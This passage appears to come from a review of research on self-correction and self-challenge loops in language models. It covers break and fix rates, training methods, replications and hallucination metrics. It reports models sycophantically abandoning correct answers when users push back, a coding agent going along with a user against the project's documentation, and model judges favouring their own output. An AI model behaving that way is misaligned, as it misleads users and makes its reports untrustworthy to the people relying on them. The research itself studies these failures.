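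Humanity's Last Exam is the closest of these tests to factual recall, and its rows look very different. When Claude revised its answers, it kept only 23% of the right ones and corrected 12% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly because so few of its original answers were right. This pattern is closer to answering the questions again from scratch than to finding errors. Neither gain in these rows was statistically significant, though DeepSeek and a smaller Gemini model made larger gains that were.

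The BoolQ rows show why the break rate deserves more attention than the fix rate. Llama fixed a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but it lost accuracy because it broke 159 right answers while fixing 122 wrong ones. Olmo fixed 96 and broke 40, so its accuracy rose. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 open models Zhang tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

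In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng report a similar pattern on two maths tests and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge. Only models with a break rate below about 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. When a prompt required GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, its break rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of only 0.2. Liu and Meng suggest that raising the fix rate, by contrast, probably takes training.

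Another way to keep revision from making correct answers wrong is to revise only the answers that seem doubtful. Zhang trained a program to pick them using signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For a small Qwen model on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, whereas selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for another Qwen model, on the cause-and-effect questions, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1%, whereas revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't establish that the program was always tested on fresh examples.

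### Models that check themselves unprompted

Reasoning models have the training that Tsui found missing from ordinary models, and most of them showed little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B can run in an ordinary mode or a reasoning mode. After a planted error, it reached the right answer 11.7% of the time in its ordinary mode and 84.3% in its reasoning mode. Adding "Wait" in the ordinary mode raised its score to 86.8%, so the model could correct errors without the reasoning mode.

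It is less clear how much reasoning models gain from checking their own answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what these models write after they first reach an answer. More than 90% of these later checks confirmed that answer, whether it was right or wrong. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would be more useful. Much of the benefit of reasoning must therefore come from the work done before the first answer.

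Longer reasoning may not help with facts at all. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort made little difference to how often models recalled facts or how well they checked them overall. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Extra reasoning did sharply cut Claude's errors on Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, but those depended on combining facts that the model could often recall.

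Training a model specifically to check facts is more promising. *Do I Really Know?* describes training small and mid-sized models on written-out checks of trivia answers, with each check ending in an answer or an abstention. The trained models withheld wrong answers while keeping considerably more of the right ones than a method that tests a model's knowledge before letting it answer.

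## When a challenge turns a right answer wrong

A challenge can raise the break rate even when it gives no evidence that the answer is wrong. Models often replace a right answer when asked only "Are you sure?" Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy matters for self-challenge because most loops present the objection as a user message, even when the model wrote it.

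### How doubt becomes a sign of error

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants questions from five datasets and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Some assistants gave up right answers even after stating high confidence in them.

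A likely cause is tuning on human preferences. If people tend to prefer answers that match their own views, tuning rewards agreement, and a user who expresses doubt has revealed a view. To test the first step, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted this equation to people's choices:

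```
P(A preferred to B)  =  σ(α₁·φ₁ + α₂·φ₂ + ... + α₂₃·φ₂₃)
```

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Selecting answers or training a model to score higher with the preference model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

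Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated the test on three datasets and separated justified from unjustified agreement. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in a second dataset and 1.5 in a third. It was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement to 2.3 points against.

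Human approval is therefore a plausible but weak and uneven cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified approval could cause it, if a model trained on many users who were right learns that agreement in general earns a reward.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, suggested another cause. Training data may contain few challenges, most of them after real mistakes, so a model learns that a challenge means its answer was wrong. They fine-tuned a small Mistral model on artificial conversations in which half of the challenges followed right answers. In the best version, the average loss of accuracy after a challenge fell from 9.5 points to 3.8. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which they kept out of the training data, it fell from 26.5 points to 12.9.

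### A few words of doubt

The same researchers ran the best-known early test, the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models from 2023 answered classification questions, received one of five challenges, and then confirmed or changed their answers. Over 67,640 conversations, they changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its right answers, and Claude 1.3 changed 59.9%. The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. It was 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

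In one of the seven tasks, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. Eight of the ten models switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent" more often than the other way. Asking a model to doubt a faithful summary could therefore lead it to object to correct details.

These models are obsolete, but Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, found the same weakness in some much newer ones. They asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, and replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" in separate conversations. The table shows the number of right answers out of 200, along with how many wrong answers each challenge corrected and how many right answers it turned wrong.

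| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | Fixed, broken | After "You are wrong!" | Fixed, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 7, 2 | 166 | 11, 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6, 72 | 114 | 11, 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 10, 9 | 49 | 11, 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 12, 6 | 77 | 18, 14 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude started with nearly the same accuracy but were vulnerable to different challenges. "Are you sure?" turned 54% of GPT-5.2's right answers wrong, compared with 7% of Claude's. "You are wrong!" did so for 23% of GPT-5.2's and 71% of Claude's. Saadat and Nemzer conclude that models learn separate responses to different kinds of challenge instead of relying on a single measure of confidence. Their data fit that conclusion, but they don't report how much reasoning each model was set to do, which could affect the results.

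The paper's summary scores are less informative than these counts. The "robustness" score is the average of accuracy before and after the challenge, so it can't distinguish a model that keeps its right answers from one that changes equal numbers of answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Another score adds the model's stated confidence (from 1 to 100) for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one. The researchers interpret Gemini's score of 13,795 as a sign of good calibration, but a model with the same accuracy would get 13,800 by always stating a confidence of 100.

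### The same argument in conversation and up for judgement

A real challenge usually includes a reason or a rival answer, so a model that changes its answer may have done so because of the argument. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the effect of the argument from the effect of a user presenting it. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. In one condition, the first model received the second model's reasoning as a follow-up message. In another, it received both answers side by side in a new prompt and was asked to pick the more accurate one.

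Seven of the eight models switched to the rival answer more often in conversation than as a judge. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its right answers in conversation and 13.4% as a judge. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 49.6% and 25.7%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, abandoning 26.8% in conversation and 35.7% as a judge.

The table gives averages over the eight models. Whenever a model's own answer was wrong, the rival answer was right, so adopting it always fixed the error.

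| How the model received the rival answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31% | 56% |
| In conversation, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| In conversation, answer only, formal wording | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The blunt last message contained no argument, yet it changed more answers than full reasoning did. It was also poor at separating wrong answers from right ones, with a gap of 17 points between the share of wrong answers fixed and the share of right answers abandoned. Judging answers side by side produced the largest gap, 25 points. Reasoning made a rival answer more persuasive even when that answer was wrong. This is a risk for self-challenge, because a model told to attack its own draft can write a fluent argument for a false conclusion.

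Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a disagreement to the model as an evaluation task in a new session. A self-challenge loop could do the same by showing the draft and a rival version together, without labelling either as the correction. The loop may also need to remove other context. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised unjustified agreement by about 7 points.

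### Wrongly and rightly challenged

When challenged, a model should keep a right answer and correct a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) measured both abilities with a "disagreement probe" of 327 questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and code. The model answers each question once. Each of 17 challengers then argues against that answer, and the model judges the argument and gives a final answer. The challengers range from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and include the tested model itself.

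A program grades the draft, the challenger's answer and the final answer, so the researchers know when the model should have kept its draft. When the draft was right and the challenge was wrong, Qwen3-8B gave the right final answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 25.1%. When the draft was wrong and the challenge was right, Qwen3-8B gave the right final answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 93.2%.

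Abbasloo and Cheng describe this as close to unconditional surrender, which fits Gemma better than Qwen. If a model switched equally often whether or not the challenge was right, its two percentages would average about 50%. Qwen's average is 69% and Gemma's is 59%, so the quality of the argument influenced both somewhat. Still, a jury of three stronger models reviewed 121 exchanges in which a model gave up a right answer and found no genuine reasoning behind any of the changes.

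The models did no better when they wrote the challenge themselves. In the simplest adversarial form of self-challenge, each model argued against its own drafts and then revised them. Average accuracy across nine public benchmarks fell from 53.3% to 50.0% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 19.9% for Gemma.

Extra computation didn't bring Qwen back to the accuracy of its drafts. One further round of self-reflection left it at 50.1%, and a vote over 64 revisions raised it to 52.2%. Voting can even make a model abandon more of its right answers. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the challenges, Qwen kept 30.6% of its right answers against wrong arguments without a vote but only 21.6% with one, because the vote selects the most common answer and most of the sampled revisions had abandoned the right one.

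Firmer instructions barely helped. The strictest prompt told the model to keep its first answer unless the opposition proved it wrong beyond doubt. On the probe, this prompt raised the share of right answers kept after wrong challenges from 53.4% to 59.5% for Qwen and from 24.8% to 30.9% for Gemma.

### Training a model to rule on its own objections

Abbasloo and Cheng's remedy is a training method called Self-Disagreement, which adds a judging step to the three-step self-challenge loop. The model writes a draft, then argues against it in a separate context, under an instruction to dispute the reasoning even where it appears correct. It then returns to its original role and judges whether the challenger's answer is right before giving its revised answer. The model isn't given the correct answer at any step, so the challenge can't be limited to wrong drafts.

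A program then compares the answers with the key and calculates a reward:

```
R  =  β·(revision right)  +  0.4·(ruling right)  +  (draft right)
      −  0.5·(surrender)  −  0.5·(stubbornness)
```

Each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not. Surrender means the draft was right and the revision was wrong. Stubbornness means the draft was wrong, the challenge was right and the revision was still wrong. β is normally 1, but 2 when the draft and the challenge are both wrong, because the model then has to find the answer from scratch. If the program can't parse the draft or the ruling, the total is −0.75.

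If the draft is right and the challenge wrong, the model earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 for rejecting the challenge and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for accepting it. If the draft is wrong and the challenge right, the model earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for accepting the challenge and −0.5 for rejecting it. The right decision earns 1.9 points more in both cases, so the reward doesn't favour rejecting challenges over accepting them.

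The model makes eight attempts at each question, and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score above the average of the eight. Training doesn't reward the challenge itself, which removes any incentive to write weak objections. Training used 476 questions that the original model answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts. The table shows how often each model ended on the right answer in the disagreement probe.

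| Situation | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft right, challenge wrong | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Draft wrong, challenge right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |
| Both right | 98.7% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Both wrong | 3.5% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| All questions | 63.5% | 75.8% | 52.1% | 67.4% |

The trained models kept far more right answers but also rejected nearly half of the right challenges. For Qwen, overall accuracy rose partly because the probe contained more than twice as many wrong challenges to right drafts as right challenges to wrong drafts. When the researchers gave the original and trained models identical drafts and challenges, the average of the first two rows rose from 68.7% to 73.8% for Qwen and from 59.0% to 76.2% for Gemma. Judgement therefore improved in both models, but Qwen's improved much less than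 its overall gain suggests.

On the nine benchmarks, Abbasloo and Cheng biased the original models towards their first answers until they switched as rarely as the trained ones. The trained models still made better decisions about which answers to keep, so the improvement wasn't just reluctance to change. The gains also held against challengers that weren't used in training, and over three rounds of challenges. Gemma's accuracy under its own repeated challenges fell from 32.0% to 21.0% without the training, and from 57.1% to 52.4% with it.

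### Which parts of the training matter

The researchers also trained Qwen in several other ways on the same questions to find out what produced the gain. The table shows results after the model challenged its own drafts in the probe. Surrenders are shown as a share of all questions, not just those where the draft was right.

| Training | Surrenders | Right after challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 62.8% |
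| Reward for the draft only, no challenge | 13.9% | 61.7% |
| Second attempt, no opposing argument | 15.0% | 60.7% |
| SCoRe | 12.2% | 64.9% |
| Full exchange, reward for the draft only | 14.0% | 61.8% |
| Full exchange, ruling required but not rewarded | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 1.0% | 73.5% |

Taking part in arguments had no effect by itself. The model abandoned right answers less often only when training rewarded the answer it gave after the challenge. Rewarding a correct ruling reduced these reversals further, but on identical exchanges it mostly made the model less willing to change its answer and did not improve its average over right and wrong challenges. When the penalty for stubbornness was raised from 0.5 to 2, the model kept fewer right answers and accepted more right challenges. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between abandoning right answers and rejecting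 right challenges.

The content of the challenge also mattered. On the nine benchmarks, Self-Disagreement raised Qwen's accuracy after a challenge by 5.9 points. Replacing the model's objections with a fixed complaint about rigour, which named no specific fault, reduced the gain to 2.7 points. Using objections from a larger Qwen model gave a gain of 5.1 points, so the larger model brought no extra benefit.

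SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024) is the closest established alternative. It also trains a model to correct itself, but without an opposing argument. The model answers, reads a prompt saying its solution might contain an error, and answers again. The first stage of training rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both answers, with a large bonus for turning a wrong answer right and an equally large penalty for turning a right answer wrong.

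Abbasloo and Cheng compared Self-Disagreement with their own version of SCoRe. SCoRe raised the accuracy of Qwen's drafts on the nine benchmarks from 53.3% to 55.3%, and Self-Disagreement raised it to 55.6%. After the model argued against those drafts, accuracy fell to 53.2% with SCoRe but rose to 55.9% with Self-Disagreement. In the probe, the SCoRe model kept 49.1% of its right answers when given wrong challenges, slightly fewer than the untrained model. The comparison favors Self-Disagreement because SCoRe's training includes no opposing arguments, but it shows that learning to revise differs from learning to withstand a bad objection.

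In the same figures, self-challenge added little even after the training designed for it. Qwen went from 55.6% on its drafts to 55.9% on its revisions, and Gemma from 36.9% to 37.8%. Before the training, self-challenge had lowered Qwen's score by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 7.1. Most of the improvement over the original models' unchallenged drafts came from better drafts.

All of this depends on questions whose answers a program can check. A biography or a summary has no single right version to check against, and a revision can avoid errors by becoming vague. Abbasloo and Cheng leave open whether a similar reward could work for such texts. They also trained only small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

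### Whether the right answer is lost

After a model accepts a false correction, the knowledge behind its first answer is still in its weights, but the model may not use that knowledge again. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) examined this in *Knowledge After Collapse*, using factual questions that each model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They contradicted the model up to four times, with growing insistence, until it adopted a particular false answer, then continued the conversation from that point in several independent ways.

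Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions. When asked those 300 questions again, it answered only 24 correctly in the same conversation, compared with 267 in a new one. A small DeepSeek reasoning model adopted the false answer almost as often, but returned to the right answer within the same conversation in all 62 cases.

The wording of the final question also differed between the continued and fresh conversations, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter test with identical wording. Llama answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full conversation in the prompt, and 42 of 46 when the prompt contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The differences for a Qwen and a DeepSeek model were not statistically significant. So for some models, a false correction causes errors by staying in the prompt. Self-Refine, which keeps earlier criticisms in the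 prompt, could preserve a bad objection in the same way.

Deleting the history can also delete correct information. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that applied whenever a model reversed its answer. The rule asked the question again without the history, in two wordings, and abstained if the answers disagreed. It reduced lasting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of conversations where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new prompts no longer contained the correction. A loop that uses external feedback would lose retrieved evidence in the same way. Labelling claims may work better than deleting them. Models repeated the false answer in 70 of 167 cases when the history asserted it, and in 13 when the history quoted it as unverified.

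### Differences between developers

The Certainty Robustness results suggest that the safest wording of a challenge depends on the model. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 38 models under social pressure and found broader differences between developers. The test scenes included a user who insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous, and another who begs for a backdated doctor's note. Newer models gave in less often, but how models resisted depended more on which developer built them than on when they were built.

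Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer an alternative. Google's models cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model, and apologised when they gave in. Meta's models questioned the user's plan more than most. OpenAI's models gave fewer warnings and almost never mentioned their own rules. Most of these scenes test behaviour more than factual knowledge, so they don't predict how often a model will abandon a right answer.

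In another of Parikh's tests, 45 models responded to statements about choices with no right answer, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" Compared with a neutral question, adding "right?" changed agreement by between −32 and +32 points, and newer models tended to resist it. When "maybe?" replaced "right?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by an average of 19.6 points. A tentative suggestion in a challenge prompt may therefore be no safer than a confident one.

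Parikh also tested coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs. A user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, much as a false objection contradicts the source of a summary. OpenAI's Codex went along without pointing out the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never did in six replies each. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies when it ran in Google's own software and in all six when it ran in another company's, so the software around a model can matter as well as the model.

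## Whether the gains hold on other datasets and newer models

Researchers developed most self-challenge loops on a few datasets, using models that are now out of date. ChallengeMe's results were uneven even on just three datasets, and Self-Refine, SummIt and Chain-of-Verification all date from 2023. Later researchers have mostly tested variants of these loops instead of repeating the original experiments, so some of the evidence on whether the gains last comes from replications of other prompting methods.

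### Stronger models tend to gain less

Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, surveyed methods that, like self-challenge loops, give an unchanged model a series of prompts and combine the results. They ran their own tests of a few methods because the original papers used such varied benchmarks and models. Results varied considerably between subjects and tasks. Methods that substantially improved weaker models often failed to improve better ones, as one would expect from the break-even formula.

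The 2026 experiments by Stav and colleagues fit both patterns. Self-correction helped Claude Haiku 4.5 far more on logic problems than on Humanity's Last Exam. On the reasoning benchmark BBEH, it helped DeepSeek V3.1 more than it helped the stronger Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Debate also improved biographies less when Ferreira and colleagues repeated the task with newer models, though they scored it differently.

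Tests of critique prompts on stronger models have found little benefit without outside evidence. The clearest examples are Polat and colleagues' chemistry experiment, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and Liu and colleagues' test of summaries, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both predate the strongest models of late 2026.

### Replications of simpler prompting techniques

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested whether five well-known effects of prompt wording would appear in a slightly different set-up. They used six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because many benchmark questions are faulty, they hand-picked 150 sound ones from each of five reasoning benchmarks. The models answered all 750 questions with and without each addition to the prompt.

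| Technique | Addition to the prompt | Original result | Average change in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up 35.9% | 0% |
| ExpertPrompting | An instruction to act as an expert | Answers judged better 48.5% of the time | +1% |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a very educated or very uneducated user | Worse answers for uneducated users | −1% for both |
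| EmotionPrompting | A plea such as "This is very important to my career" | "115%" relative improvement | +1% |
| Re-Reading | The question a second time | Accuracy up 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant only for two Llama 3 models |

The 115% figure for EmotionPrompting came from selecting the best of 11 emotional phrases. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original paper's results over all the phrases, the improvement was only 2.58%. Choosing the best of five thresholds may have inflated ChallengeMe's results in the same way, though probably by less.

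The replication is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. Each technique's average covers 4,500 answers, enough to rule out anything like the original gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Results for one model on one benchmark are much less certain because each covers only 150 answers. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama 3-70B gained 8.67 points on CommonsenseQA, or 13 more correct answers, but the gain was not statistically significant. The same model lost 11.33 points on StrategyQA. That loss was statistically significant, but with 30 combinations of model and benchmark, one or two would reach significance by chance.

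The statistical tests also appear to treat answers with and without the addition as unrelated samples, although the questions were the same. A more sensitive test would count only the questions where the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

None of the five techniques is a self-challenge loop. Vaugrante and colleagues dropped "Are you sure?" from the emotional phrases because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the task. They suggest that chain-of-thought prompting produced no gain because newer models may already do what the prompt requests. The same could be true of self-challenge, since reasoning models often check their work without being told to.

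The same researchers added two older models and a sixth technique in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025). They again found almost no significant differences.

Step-by-step reasoning had a very different result in medical tests. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks designed to measure medical hallucination. Asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, although it already reasons before it answers.

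These tasks may suit the technique unusually well, because physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that written reasoning lets a model verify itself, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the reasoning prevented the errors in the first place.

### Elaborate methods against a plain prompt in software testing

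A similar comparison comes from software engineering, where several tools guide a language model through writing unit tests, short programs that check whether parts of a larger program work. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) compares four of these tools with a short prompt asking for tests that cover all the code. One tool, HITS, first has the model divide the code into smaller blocks. Another, CoverUp, finds lines the tests have not yet run and asks for more tests.

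Earlier evaluations mostly used GPT-3.5. Konstantinou and colleagues used three 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, on six complete Java projects. The table shows line coverage, the share of the projects' lines of code that the tests ran.

| Model | HITS | SymPrompt | TestSpark | CoverUp | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.4% | 41.0% | 23.7% | 38.9% | 50.0% |
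| DeepSeek V3 | 48.5% | 33.7% | 25.2% | 42.1% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 36.6% | 52.3% |

The plain prompt scored highest with every model. The paper reports that with GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt beat HITS by 17.72%, but that is relative to HITS's score. The absolute difference is about 7.5 percentage points.

With the plain prompt, as with the four tools, a program ran the generated tests and returned any errors to the model for up to five rounds of repair. So the experiment suggests that the tools' extra guidance was unnecessary, not that external feedback was. This agrees with Polat and colleagues' results in chemistry, where evidence from a database helped but self-criticism didn't.

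The advantage also varied between projects. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt covered 45.6% of the lines in Amazon's Event-ruler, compared with 9.0% for HITS, but it had the highest line coverage on only three of the six projects. The methods also used different amounts of computation. Averaged over the three models, SymPrompt made 5,602 requests, the plain prompt 11,815 and HITS 16,735. The plain prompt's extra requests could therefore explain part of its lead over SymPrompt, but not its lead over HITS.

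Konstantinou and colleagues did not run the older models for comparison. The tools may have lost their advantage because models improved, or because this plain prompt, with its repair rounds, was a stronger baseline than those in the original papers.

### Which findings about models have faded

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how long findings about language models remain true. They repeated the set-ups of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They then compared the line's value on September 30, 2026 with the effect in the original paper. In simplified form:

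```
e  =  effect on the trend line in September 2026 / effect in the original paper
```

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as first reported, and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counts as expired if e is 0.2 or less. For example, a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. On this simplified measure, the finding expires once the trend line falls to 11%.

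Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had strengthened. Most had weakened or expired within 15 months of publication.

The finding that models fabricate references is among those that no longer hold generally. Given the same prompts as in 2023, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Models still hallucinate in niche domains and invent names for software packages, but less than before. The difference between references and niche subjects fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining. Most titles appear in many places, so a better model can learn them, while obscure facts may appear once or never.

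Fake references still appear in published work, even though the best models now produce almost none. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and preprints, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. That would be more than 0.13% of the year's references, since the 111 million also include references from other years. Researchers writing in 2025 had older models than the best ones Queen and Zou tested, and even a small error rate produces many fake references when so many people use models.

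None of the findings that Queen and Zou name as expired or weakened is about self-correction. Their study therefore gives more evidence about the problems that self-challenge is supposed to solve than about whether it works. If a model rarely invents references, asking it to check for invented ones will correct little and can still cause it to remove real ones.

Two of the three findings that became stronger are relevant to the challenge step. Models acting as judges now favour their own output more than the original research found, and their praise follows the user's preferences more closely. A model that writes better drafts may therefore still score them too leniently, especially if the prompt suggests that the user likes them.

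### Why surrender has faded in some tests and not in others

Queen and Zou also class as expired the tendency of models to abandon correct answers when challenged. This seems to contradict several experiments in the previous section, including the disagreement probe, in which small models gave up many correct answers. The experiments used different models and challenges, so the results can be reconciled.

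A finding can stop holding for newer models on average and still hold strongly for some of them. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, for example, "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon far more right answers than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Size probably matters too, since the two models that did worst in the disagreement probe have 8 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

The probe's challengers also wrote arguments for their objections. A model that has learned to resist doubt stated without reasons may still yield to a well-written case for a wrong answer. A single challenge also doesn't test the effect of repetition. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a study of seven models in which answers that seemed reliable in one exchange could become unstable after a user repeated a false claim. Self-challenge often resembles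 these harder tests, because the critic gives reasons and may repeat an objection over several rounds.

An expired effect can still be large enough to do harm. Suppose a paper found that models abandoned half of their right answers when challenged, and the rate later fell to 10%. The finding would have expired, but a model that is right 90% of the time would still lose 9 points of accuracy by abandoning 10% of its right answers. It would have to fix 90% of its wrong answers to make up for that loss.

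### Current hallucination rates

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience* (2025), one of the main current tests of factual recall. It has 6,000 questions in six broad subject areas, generated by a model from academic and industry sources. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 highest for accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 lowest for hallucination rate, at 17%. By the middle of the year, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small cannot answer many of the questions correctly, so it almost certainly reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong.

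The test's hallucination rate is the share of responses other than right answers in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering partly correctly:

```
hallucination rate  =  wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)
```

Other tests divide by the total number of questions, or by the number the model tried to answer. The choice makes a large difference. The table applies all three calculations to the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported for two older OpenAI models.

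| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Questions the model answered | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| Questions it did not get right | 96.7% | 24.8% |

GPT-5-mini's rate could therefore be 21%, 25% or 57% for the same answers. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong, although the first two figures would make it seem fairly reliable.

Leaving right answers out of the denominator causes a particular problem for tests of self-challenge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then challenges its answers. The challenge might correct ten wrong answers, or it might make the model withdraw ten right ones.

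| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Ten wrong answers corrected | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Ten right answers withdrawn | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% |

The hallucination rate falls to 50% in both cases, even though the second challenge removed no errors and made the model less useful. AA-Omniscience also has an index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, that avoids this problem. It would rise from 20 to 40 in the first case and fall to 10 in the second.

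Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both AA-Omniscience, which measures factuality, and a leaderboard that measures how faithful summaries are to their sources. The leaderboard uses the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a model trained to detect whether a summary agrees with its source, and reports the share of summaries that fail this check. Because the two tests measure different things, a model could have a rate of 5% on one and 50% on the other without any contradiction.

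Hallucination rates also depend on the unit counted. If every summary in a set makes 40 claims, each containing exactly one false claim, the rate is 2.5% by claim and 100% by summary. Converting one published rate into another requires the underlying counts.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test of self-challenge would run the same base model with and without the loop. The first prompt must state all the requirements in both cases, because Huang and colleagues showed that adding them only at the challenge step can produce an artificial gain. Two further conditions would help explain any improvement:

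| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Draft only | Provides the starting point |
| Draft, then a request to rewrite it, without objections | Shows what a second attempt achieves by itself |
| Draft, challenge and revision | Shows what the objections add |
| The same amount of computation without a challenge | Shows whether another method would use it better |

For short answers, the last condition could be a vote over several independent answers. For summaries, the model could list the most important claims with their evidence before writing, which worked about as well as revision for Liu and colleagues. The researchers should match the total number of tokens across conditions, including those the model rereads, because one request can use far more computation than another.

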